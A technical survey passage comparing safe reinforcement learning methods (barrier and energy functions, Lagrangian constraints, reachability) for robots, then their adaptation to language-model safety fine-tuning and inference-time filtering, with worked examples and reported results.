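SSAC used no simulator for trials, which makes its comparison with the Lagrangian methods fairer, but it still had the advantage of the safety index. The AutoCost experiments suggest that this advantage matters, because PPO-Lagrangian also reached zero violations in them once it had a more informative cost.

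### Unequal goals

The costs of CAL and SSM differ partly because the two methods had different targets. CAL had a budget of 25, which it narrowly missed with a final cost of 28, while SSM had a limit of zero.

Setting every budget to zero is also a problem, because the standard multiplier can then never fall. A zero-budget test is relevant to applications that cannot accept any violations, but it is the setting that suits Lagrangian methods least.

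Testing at a single budget also doesn't show how a method trades reward for safety. Wagner and colleagues varied β between 0.6 and 0.9 and found that SB-TRPO's reward fell almost linearly as safety improved. Plotting this trade-off for every method would show which one earns the most reward at a given level of safety.

### Who designs and runs the tests

In all the tests above, the team that developed the featured method ran the experiments and chose the tasks, the settings and when to stop training. Even a careful team is likely to understand its own algorithm better than the ones it is compared with.

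Shared benchmark suites limit this freedom by fixing the tasks and sometimes supplying the baselines. In 2023, Jiaming Ji and colleagues extended Safety Gym into Safety Gymnasium and added SafePO, a library of safe learning algorithms. Wagner and colleagues took all ten of their baselines from SafePO and kept its default settings. This avoids errors from reimplementing the baselines, but Safety Gymnasium's usual budget is 25, and settings that work well there may not suit a budget of zero.

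GUARD also provides common tasks, but it shares authors with papers on energy-function methods. Weiye Zhao and Changliu Liu co-wrote both GUARD and the ISSA paper, and Liu also co-wrote the SSAC paper. Shared authors can also make a comparison more reliable. Sylvia Herbert worked on both RESPO and SSM, so the SSM team that reran RESPO included one of RESPO's designers.

Ray and colleagues introduced no new algorithm in their 2019 study, so they had less reason to favor a particular method. However, neither that study nor the filter benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues compared an energy function with a Lagrangian method, so they do not show which is better.

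### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test would give every method the same information about danger. Researchers could train each Lagrangian baseline twice, once with the usual cost and once with a cost based on the safety index. If the second version matched the energy-function method, the added information would explain the difference between that method and the first version. Methods that need a simulator would form a separate group, and the total number of simulated steps would include those used to try out actions.

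The methods would also share the same type of policy and underlying learning algorithm, since a diffusion policy alone made a large difference in the car task. Researchers would set the cost limits and the end of training in advance. They would report results by both training steps and computing time, because the two can give different rankings. When the task was to fly a drone to a target position, SSM needed twice as many steps as CAL but trained in less time than any other method.

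Direct comparisons should include tasks with many obstacles. ISSA's proof assumes that only one obstacle is critical at a time, and its Safety Gym tests had at most four obstacles. SB-TRPO's hardest tasks had many more hazards, so the existing results do not show whether ISSA would reach zero violations where SB-TRPO could not.

A task with a known best answer also helps, because the result then does not depend on how well the baselines were tuned. Hao and colleagues used emergency braking and calculated the best safe result by convex optimisation. Their policy came within 1.05% of that result on average and had no violations in the states they tested.

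Finally, detecting rare failures requires more training runs and more test episodes. If a method fails completely in one training run out of five, a test with five runs will miss the failure about a third of the time, and a test with two runs will miss it 64% of the time. To be 95% confident that a policy has violations in fewer than one episode in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 independent test episodes without a violation. Li and colleagues' speed-limit tests used 250 episodes per method in each task.

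## What happens when the model or the energy function is wrong

The guarantees of energy-function and reachability methods depend on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. ISSA's predictions in Safety Gym were always right because it tested its actions in the same simulator that ran the task. A real robot has worn brakes and noisy sensors, and it moves among people whose behaviour no model predicts exactly.

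### Weaker brakes than expected

In the braking example, the designer chose the index φ = 1.1 − d + 0.5v for brakes that slow the robot at 4 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second, the robot starts to brake 2.1 metres from the obstacle. If a wet floor reduces the deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, φ rises at first even under full braking, so the proof no longer applies. The robot still stops 1.43 metres from the obstacle, outside the 1-metre limit. It would break the limit only if the deceleration fell below about 1.8 metres per second squared.

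A filter based on the exact reachability value has no such reserve. It lets the robot wait to brake until it is 1.5 metres from the obstacle, the last safe point if its braking deceleration is 4. If the deceleration is only 3, the robot would stop 0.83 metres from the obstacle. So although the extra caution reduces reward when the model is right, it can prevent a violation when the model is wrong.

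### Decisions at fixed intervals

The original design rule assumes that the controller reacts continuously. Suppose the robot decides only twice a second. When it is 2.15 metres from an obstacle and approaching at 2 metres per second, φ is −0.05, so the safe set algorithm lets it keep its speed. Half a second later, it is 1.15 metres away and needs 0.5 metres to stop, so it stops 0.65 metres from the obstacle. If it decided ten times a second, it could stop 1.45 metres away.

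A controller can also misjudge an action if it uses only the current slope of φ, because φ may curve during the step. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a simulated robot that controls its speed and rate of turn. Here φ depends on how close the robot's line of travel passes to an obstacle. The simulation ran for 100 steps of 0.01 seconds each, and φ jumped to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60 when the controller calculated its actions for steps of 0.00001 seconds. When it used the true step length, φ fell steadily until it was below zero.

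The paper's corrected rule combines the larger margin σ described earlier with a new condition on k:

(η₀/Δt + v_max) / k ≤ the smaller of maximum braking and maximum acceleration.

Here Δt is the length of a step, and η₀ is the decrease in φ that the rule requires per step when the robot heads straight towards or away from the obstacle. The rule requires a smaller decrease when the robot is passing sideways, because braking then has little effect on the distance. With a top speed of 2, braking and acceleration of 4, steps of 0.1 seconds and η₀ = 0.05, k must be at least 0.625 instead of 0.5.

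The proof also holds only if the time steps are short enough. If the angle between the robot's heading and the obstacle can change by up to 2 radians per second, the limit for this robot is about 0.098 seconds, so steps of 0.1 seconds are slightly too long. A designer therefore needs to check the paper's assumptions, even though the paper describes them as easy to meet.

### Two obstacles at once

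ISSA's proof assumes that at most one obstacle is critical at a time. Every available action is then acceptable for the other obstacles, so the robot only needs an action that is safe for the critical one. If two are critical, the action must be safe for both, and such an action may not exist.

Suppose the robot drives at 2 metres per second towards an obstacle 2.1 metres ahead, while a vehicle 2.1 metres behind it travels at a constant 4 metres per second. Both gaps are closing at 2 metres per second, so φ is zero for both. To keep φ from rising, the robot must brake at 4 metres per second squared for the obstacle ahead, but accelerate at the same rate for the vehicle behind. Turning does not help at first, because it changes the robot's direction before it changes either closing speed.

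For longer time steps, an obstacle counts as critical if its φ could reach zero within one step. With the original index and 0.1-second steps, φ can change by about 0.4 per step when the robot drives straight. While one obstacle is critical, the robot must therefore be more than 2.5 metres from any other obstacle it is approaching at 2 metres per second.

Busy roads often violate this condition. In their junction task, Ma and colleagues used four distance constraints for each nearby vehicle. The design rule does not guarantee that a safe action always existed there, so the evidence for SSAC at the junction is its low collision rate in the experiment.

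### From certainty to probability

The proofs for ISSA and SSAC also assume that each action has only one possible outcome. Gaussian disturbances can be arbitrarily large, so under them no policy is certain to be safe.

Suppose a robot always aims to stay 0.5 metres from a limit, and a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres shifts it at each step. The chance of crossing the limit is about 1 in 3.5 million per step. Over 1,000 steps it is about 0.03%, but over 10 million steps, or 12 days at ten steps per second, it is about 94%. A safety claim for such a robot therefore has to be a joint chance constraint, which requires the chance of any unsafe state between step 0 and a stated step T to be at most δ.

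A cap on expected cost also limits this probability, because P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a for any nonnegative X and positive a (Markov's inequality). In the table, X is the number of unsafe steps in an episode.

| Budget d | Chance of at least one unsafe step | Chance of at least 100 unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | No useful limit | At most 25% |
| 1 | No useful limit | At most 1% |
| 0.01 | At most 1% | At most 0.01% |

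Safety Gymnasium's usual budget of 25 allows a violation in every episode. A budget of 0.01 guarantees that at least 99% of episodes are free of violations, but it is stricter than necessary. A policy that is unsafe for 500 steps in 1% of episodes also meets the 99% requirement, although its expected cost is 5.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses this connection to train robots. An unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1), and a safe step has a cost of −δ/(T + 1). If the expected total cost is zero or less, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so the probability of any violation is also at most δ. Training directly on the probability tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse, so the experiments used a smoother cost that also rises as the robot nears the edge of the safe set.

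Discounting weakens this guarantee because late violations count for less. For episodes of 500 steps and δ = 1%, the paper's formula bounds the chance of a violation at 1.3% when γ = 0.999, but at about 30% when γ = 0.99. A designer can restore the 1% limit by tightening the constraint, which makes the policy more cautious.

### Errors in a learned critic

Reachability methods have another source of error because they learn their safety values from data. Li and colleagues prove that if the critic's error in Safe Score Matching never exceeds ε, the only states the algorithm can wrongly accept are those whose true V_g is above 0 and at most ε.

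With ε = 0.2 metres in the braking example, a state with a true value of 0.1 could have an estimate of −0.1 and look safe. From that state, even the safest policy would bring the robot 0.1 metres too close to the obstacle. A state with a true value of 0.3 could never look safe. The same limit applies to actions and their Q_g values.

A designer who knows ε can prevent these mistakes by accepting only estimates of −ε or less. The agent may then reject safe states with true values between −2ε and 0. Li and colleagues kept the threshold at zero in their experiments.

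In practice, ε is unknown. It is the largest error over all the states and actions that the algorithm checks, so a test on sampled states can easily miss it. Measuring any error also requires the true value, which researchers can calculate only for small systems. The critic's training data change with the policy, so an error that was small earlier may grow. Discounting adds to ε even if training is perfect, as in the icy corridor.

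### Proving that a learned barrier function is valid

For small systems, researchers can prove that an energy function is valid. They must show that every state with φ ≤ 0 is acceptable and that each such state has an available action that satisfies the barrier condition. A continuous system has infinitely many states, so a verification program checks whole regions at a time.

Suppose a region covers distances from 2.4 to 2.6 metres and speeds from 1.8 to 2 metres per second. The braking index φ lies between −0.6 and −0.3 throughout this region, so the program can confirm that the whole region is inside the set φ ≤ 0. For distances from 2.0 to 2.2 metres at the same speeds, φ lies between −0.2 and 0.1, so the program must divide the region and check each part.

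Such limits are harder to find when φ is a neural network. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can search for a state that breaks the conditions or prove that none exists. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) instead encloses the network's output between linear upper and lower bounds in each region. It makes the regions smallest where a value it must check is close to zero. In tests on identical networks, this method was much faster than SMT-based verification, and it also worked on significantly larger networks.

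If verification fails, the network needs more training. FOSSIL, an existing tool, often alternates between training and verification many times, and one cycle can take up to 1,000 training epochs. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) includes verification over whole regions in the training loss, so the barrier function is valid once training converges. A simple network was enough for a linear system with four state variables, but it failed on a benchmark with non-polynomial equations, even after 10,000 epochs. That benchmark needed a deeper network, and deeper networks generally took longer.

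Dividing the states into regions also takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. With ten intervals per variable, a system with four variables has 10,000 regions and a drone with 12 has a trillion. A complete proof still applies only to the equations that the verifier used, so it does not guarantee the safety of a robot whose brakes are weaker than the ones modeled in those equations.

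### Noisy sensors

A policy can choose the wrong action if its sensors mismeasure the distance or speed of an obstacle. Ma and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the observations of their trained SSAC policy at the simulated junction. The highest of the four noise levels had standard deviations of 0.2 metres for other vehicles' positions, 0.2 metres per second for their speeds and 5.6 degrees for their headings.

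They then measured the quantity that SSAC's critic learns to predict, which is positive when a step breaks the energy condition. The values varied more as the noise increased, but the maximum stayed at zero, so no measured step broke the condition.

The test used white noise, which produces a new, unrelated error at each step, so the errors tend to cancel out over time. It did not cover constant errors, such as those from a misaligned sensor that always places other vehicles 0.2 metres too far away.

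### Filters that do not prevent violations

Cao and colleagues compared several safety methods on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The methods included a filter based on a control barrier function and Simplex, which hands control to a fallback controller when the system nears the edge of a precomputed safe region. The table shows the average number of violations.

| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose control | Drone | Four-legged robot |
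|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no safety method | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Control barrier function filter | 44 | 13 | 877 | 17,502 |
| Simplex filter | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Lagrangian method | 99 | 24 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| Cao and colleagues' blended policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A valid barrier function with an accurate model would have prevented violations under any policy. The filter's violations therefore suggest that at least one of its assumptions failed, although the figures do not show which. On the four-legged robot, the filter had nine times as many violations as the agent with no safety method.

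Lagrangian methods make fewer assumptions, so they have fewer guarantees that can fail when an assumption is wrong. They need no model of the robot and no limit on the number of critical obstacles, and the CMDP already allows for random outcomes. If worn brakes cause more collisions during training, the measured cost rises and the multiplier increases in response. A filter with a fixed model doesn't adjust this way, so it can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

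Despite this advantage, the Lagrangian method had more violations than the barrier function filter in every task in these tests. The correction also works only while the agent is learning, so a fixed Lagrangian policy cannot adapt either if the brakes wear out after training.

### Margins and model correction

Control engineers respond to model errors by adding a safety margin and using new data to correct the model. RL-CBF does both for an energy function, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* does the same for a budget on expected cost. Its algorithm samples many possible models of the environment and requires the policy to meet a tightened budget in all of them. After each episode, it adjusts the models to stay within the range that the new data allow. As this range narrows, the policy can become less cautious.

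The proof requires at least one of the sampled models to be within a distance ζ of the true one everywhere. It then reduces the budget by

ζ √n T² c_max / σ_w,

where n is the number of state variables, T the number of steps, c_max the highest possible cost of a step and σ_w the standard deviation of the noise. With n = 4, T = 100, c_max = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, reducing the budget by only 1 requires a ζ of 0.000005. Finding a model this close by random sampling could take an enormous number of attempts. The paper acknowledges that the required number can be large, but reports that far fewer models were enough in practice.

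The method still requires the designer to know a limit on the initial model's error, and at least one policy must be safe under every model within that limit. The paper argues that without any such prior knowledge, nobody can certify a policy as safe before trying it.

### Trials on real robots

The same paper tested a neural-network version on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres, making 60 control decisions per second. The networks first learned from recordings of the real car. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. In three training runs, the car earned more reward than with its initial policy and met its cost limit throughout. A version that used only the average of the cost estimates had higher costs.

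Cao and colleagues trained their blended policy on a real cart-pole. A Raspberry Pi made 50 decisions per second while a remote workstation updated the policy. In three runs, the agent learned safely and gradually relied less on the safe controller. Cao and colleagues caution that an inaccurate or overcautious model can still limit what the agent learns.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports trials on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Aaron Ames, who helped develop control barrier functions, co-wrote the paper, but its method limits expected cost and does not filter actions. It applies a condition much like a barrier function's to each policy update:

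αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0.

V is the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, ξ is the direction of the update, and α and β are positive settings. A policy well within the limit can change freely, but one at the limit must not raise its cost. The last term accounts for curvature, as the corrected design rule does for φ.

The humanoid's policies made 50 decisions per second. When walking, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres above the ground and tilt no more than 20 degrees sideways or 29 degrees forwards or backwards. When squatting, it had to keep its base above 0.4 metres, and when crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 0.2 metres.

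In simulated squatting, with five training runs per method, the new method was safer than PPO-Lagrangian and earned a very similar reward. It was also safer than CPO and earned more. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well, but only with the right penalty, which varied greatly between tasks.

The policies then ran on the real robots without further training. The humanoid performed the movements, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles without leaving its arena. These trials show that the policies can work outside simulation, but not how often they fail.

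The method's theory gives a high-probability limit on the excess cost during training, but it requires a lot of data. Suppose each episode's safety score lies between −1 and 1, and the designer wants to estimate its average to within 0.01 over 1,000 updates, with at most a 5% chance of failure. The formula then requires at least 226,000 episodes per update, and estimating the gradients takes even more. The experiments used fewer episodes than this and larger updates than the theory allows, but according to the paper, the policies were considerably safer in practice than the theory guarantees.

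## Average and per-response safety limits in language model training

Developers who fine-tune language models can also limit either the average harm or the harm in each response. The standard constrained method enforces an average limit with a Lagrange multiplier. Other researchers have adapted per-response penalties, tracking of the remaining harm budget, and barrier functions to text.

### Text generation as a decision problem

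A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the language model is the policy. Each action adds its token to the text, so the next state is certain once the action is chosen. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model is trained to score responses using people's choices between pairs of responses. The predicted probability that a person prefers a response with score R₁ to one with score R₂ is 1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)). If the first response scores 2 points higher, the model predicts that about 88% of people would choose it.

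Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a cost model trained on separate judgements of harm. Raters compared the harmfulness of two responses and also labelled each one as safe or unsafe, checking for 14 kinds of harm. The labels fix the zero point of the cost, so a positive cost means a harmful response and a negative cost means a harmless one. This cost therefore resembles the constraint function g more than the cost in an ordinary CMDP, which is never negative.

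### Safe RLHF: a limit on the average

Dai and colleagues first wrote the problem with a limit on every response:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and response y.

They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a limit on the average, E[C(x, y)] ≤ d. Their algorithm raises or lowers λ during training, as PPO-Lagrangian does.

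In 2023 they applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Human raters flagged 53.08% of the original model's responses as harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. The raters also found the final model more helpful. From the second round, the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers in deliberate attacks, so the multiplier was not the only cause.

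A separate test compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. High penalties sacrificed helpfulness and low ones sacrificed safety. Even the moderate penalties of 1 and 2 improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

The average limit is still widely used. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the standard constrained objective, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the same trade-off while a model generates text, without retraining it.

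### How safe answers offset harmful ones

Because costs can be negative, very safe responses can cancel out harmful ones in the average. Suppose two models each answer the same three prompts. The last column averages the costs after replacing negative ones with zero, so only harmful responses add to it.

| Model | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average cost | Average harmful cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
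| A | −10 | −2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Both models meet an average limit of zero, although model A's third response is harmful. Under a stricter limit of −1.5, model A would pass and model B would fail, even though model B gave no harmful responses. In a Lagrangian method, lowering the cost of response 1 from −10 to −16 also improves the objective as much as making response 3 harmless.

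Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They started one experiment with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a penalty on each unsafe response made the model safer, but training with the average limit did not.

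### Rectified policy optimization

Peng and colleagues' method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), maximises

E[R(x, y)] − λ E[max(C(x, y), 0)],

with a further term that keeps the model close to its starting version. The penalty weight λ rises in proportion to the average harmful cost and never falls, like a Lagrange multiplier with a budget of zero.

This steady rise does less damage than in an ordinary CMDP because RePO treats safe and unsafe responses separately. It trains on safe responses for reward alone, whatever the value of λ. For unsafe responses, it weights reward and cost in the ratio 1 to λ, so at λ = 3 the cost has 75% of the weight.

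Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a limit on every response if λ can grow without bound. In practice they cap λ, so some harmful responses can remain. The table shows their results for two language models. OpenAI's GPT-4 provided a second judgement of safety.

| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
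| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

With Alpaca, Safe RLHF's average cost was far below zero, yet the cost model still rated 9% of its responses as harmful. RePO more than halved that share and earned more reward. The Llama comparison is fairer because Peng and colleagues trained both versions themselves, whereas for Alpaca they used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already published. But RePO also lowered Llama's average cost much further than Safe RLHF did, so stronger overall pressure towards safety may explain part of its advantage.

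The same cost model guided the training and scored the responses, which may inflate the safety figures. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses as safe, though on a partly different set of prompts.

### Limiting the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the full distribution of costs before and after training. Its method, risk-sensitive alignment via dominance (RAD), sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. The average improvement across ranks must reach a set amount, and ranks where the cost rises count as zero.

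This rule can still let safe responses offset harmful ones. If the original costs are −2, 0 and 2 and the new ones are −35, 0 and 5, the improvements are 33, 0 and 0. Their average is 11, which meets a requirement of 10 even though the worst response has become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues report that such losses usually shrink towards zero as training converges. Some versions of RAD also give more weight to the highest costs.

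They tested seven versions of RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, with three training runs each. Safe RLHF gave harmless responses to 93% of prompts, according to the cost model. Five versions of RAD scored 94% to 97%, and the other two scored 88% and 92%. The highest-scoring version used only the highest costs, and it was less helpful than Safe RLHF.

On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, a separate language model judged this version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%. The rest were ties. The results varied by several percentage points between runs, so this small lead is weak evidence of an advantage on unfamiliar prompts.

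*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) improved the learned cost instead. Its model's responses were judged more harmless than the starting model's 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and were also slightly more helpful than Safe RLHF's. For ordinary PPO, trained only for helpfulness, the harmlessness figure was 60.7%. The paper concludes that helpfulness and harmlessness partly go together in text, whereas a robot's speed tends to conflict with avoiding collisions.

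### InferenceGuard: a budget for each response

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) leave the language model unchanged and search for safe responses as it generates text. Their method, InferenceGuard, samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and extends those. It tracks the remaining safety budget as Sauté RL does and gives a very poor score to any continuation that has used it up. A critic can also predict whether an unfinished response will stay within budget. If no continuation is safe, the algorithm samples once more and avoids the tokens that failed.

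The researchers also ran beam search, a simpler method, with two scoring rules. One subtracted 5 for each unit of cost, and the other tracked the budget. The table shows results with 128 continuations and a budget of 10. Beaver-v3 is a version of Alpaca trained with Safe RLHF.

| Model | Method | Reward | Average cost | Responses within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | No search | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29% |
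| Alpaca-7B | Beam search, penalty | 6.58 | −1.02 | 50% |
| Alpaca-7B | Beam search, tracked budget | 8.29 | 0.64 | 59% |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91% |
| Beaver-v3 | No search | 5.83 | −2.89 | 76% |
| Beaver-v3 | Beam search, penalty | 8.63 | −4.21 | 87% |
| Beaver-v3 | Beam search, tracked budget | 10.31 | −2.94 | 97% |
| Beaver-v3 | InferenceGuard with critic | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% |

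With both models, the penalty method had a lower average cost than the budget-tracking method, but more of its responses went over budget. Each comparison used the same language model and number of continuations, so this is direct evidence that a lower average can come with more failures. Ji and colleagues call the penalty version Lagrangian, but they fixed λ in advance, so the test does not show how well a learned multiplier would do.

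They prove that the best policy stays within budget with probability 1, provided that some policy can always do so. The practical search has no such guarantee because it tries only a limited number of continuations. With this search, 9% of Alpaca's responses still went over budget, and generation took 71 seconds per response instead of about one.

The proof also requires nonnegative costs, but the cost model can give negative scores. If these counted towards the budget, harmless sentences early in a response could offset harmful ones later.

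### CBF-LLM: a barrier function for the next token

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, use a text classifier as a barrier function b, which is zero or more for acceptable text. After text x, their filter allows a token t only if

b(x followed by t) ≥ γ b(x), with γ between 0 and 1.

If b(x) = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, the filter allows a token that lowers b to 0.4 but blocks one that lowers it to 0.2, even though the text would still be acceptable. At γ = 0, it acts as a simple blocklist, rejecting only tokens that make b negative. The filter checks tokens from most to least likely until 30 pass, then samples one from their rescaled probabilities.

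*Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) tested whether Llama 3 could keep its text positive in tone, not whether it could avoid harm. In 100 continuations of one sentence, the blocklist rejected 210 tokens per response, while two barrier filters rejected 138 and 162. Miyaoka and Inoue then tested 50 different openings. Another language model scored the results, and higher scores were better.

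| Filter | Tokens rejected | Positive tone | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.242 | 0.375 |
| γ = 0 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.368 | 0.358 |
| γ = 0.2 | 299 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.363 | 0.364 |
| γ = 0.6 | 335 | 0.350 | 0.347 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.385 | 0.327 |
| γ = 1 | 10,500 | 0.660 | 0.324 |

For γ between 0.2 and 0.6, the text was no more positive than with the blocklist, so the gradual limit added little in this test. At γ = 1, each token had to keep the text at least as positive as before, and one response ended in a string of cheerful hashtags.

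Among later methods, *BarrierSteer* (2026) applies barrier conditions to the language model's internal state instead of its list of tokens. *RBCBF* goes back to an earlier point in the text and continues from there under a barrier condition. This is possible because software can delete a draft, an option a robot does not have after a collision.

### What does not carry over from robotics

A robot's designer usually knows the constraint, such as a minimum distance, but is less sure how the robot will move. In text generation, the effect of an action is known exactly, but the constraint is a score from a learned model. Dai and colleagues' cost models matched human safety labels for 96% of test responses in the first round and about 85% in the next two. So even if every response were guaranteed to score below zero, people might still find some of them unsafe.

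Text also has no physical distance or speed from which to build a safety index. A single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so nothing limits how fast danger can grow in the way a robot's top speed does. Classifiers trained on complete texts can misjudge unfinished ones. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter might block before the sentence turns positive. Their later version checks three tokens at a time, which reduces the problem but cannot remove it for longer sentences.

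Finally, a safe continuation may not exist. For a robot, engineers can use the design rule to show that enough braking is always available. CBF-LLM has no equivalent proof, and its search fails if fewer than 30 tokens pass the test. Ji and colleagues assume that a safe policy exists.

Some proofs cover simplified models of text generation. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* treats a language model as a system that changes continuously and proves that controlling only the first token is enough to make a wide range of functions valid barrier functions. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a result of this kind for toxicity classifiers, and the result holds for almost every choice of the language model's weights.

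*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh et al., 2026) also uses a continuous-time model. It adds a margin because an ordinary barrier filter lets text come arbitrarily close to the toxicity limit. Its proof that a safe control exists depends on conditions that must be certified for the language model and the classifier.
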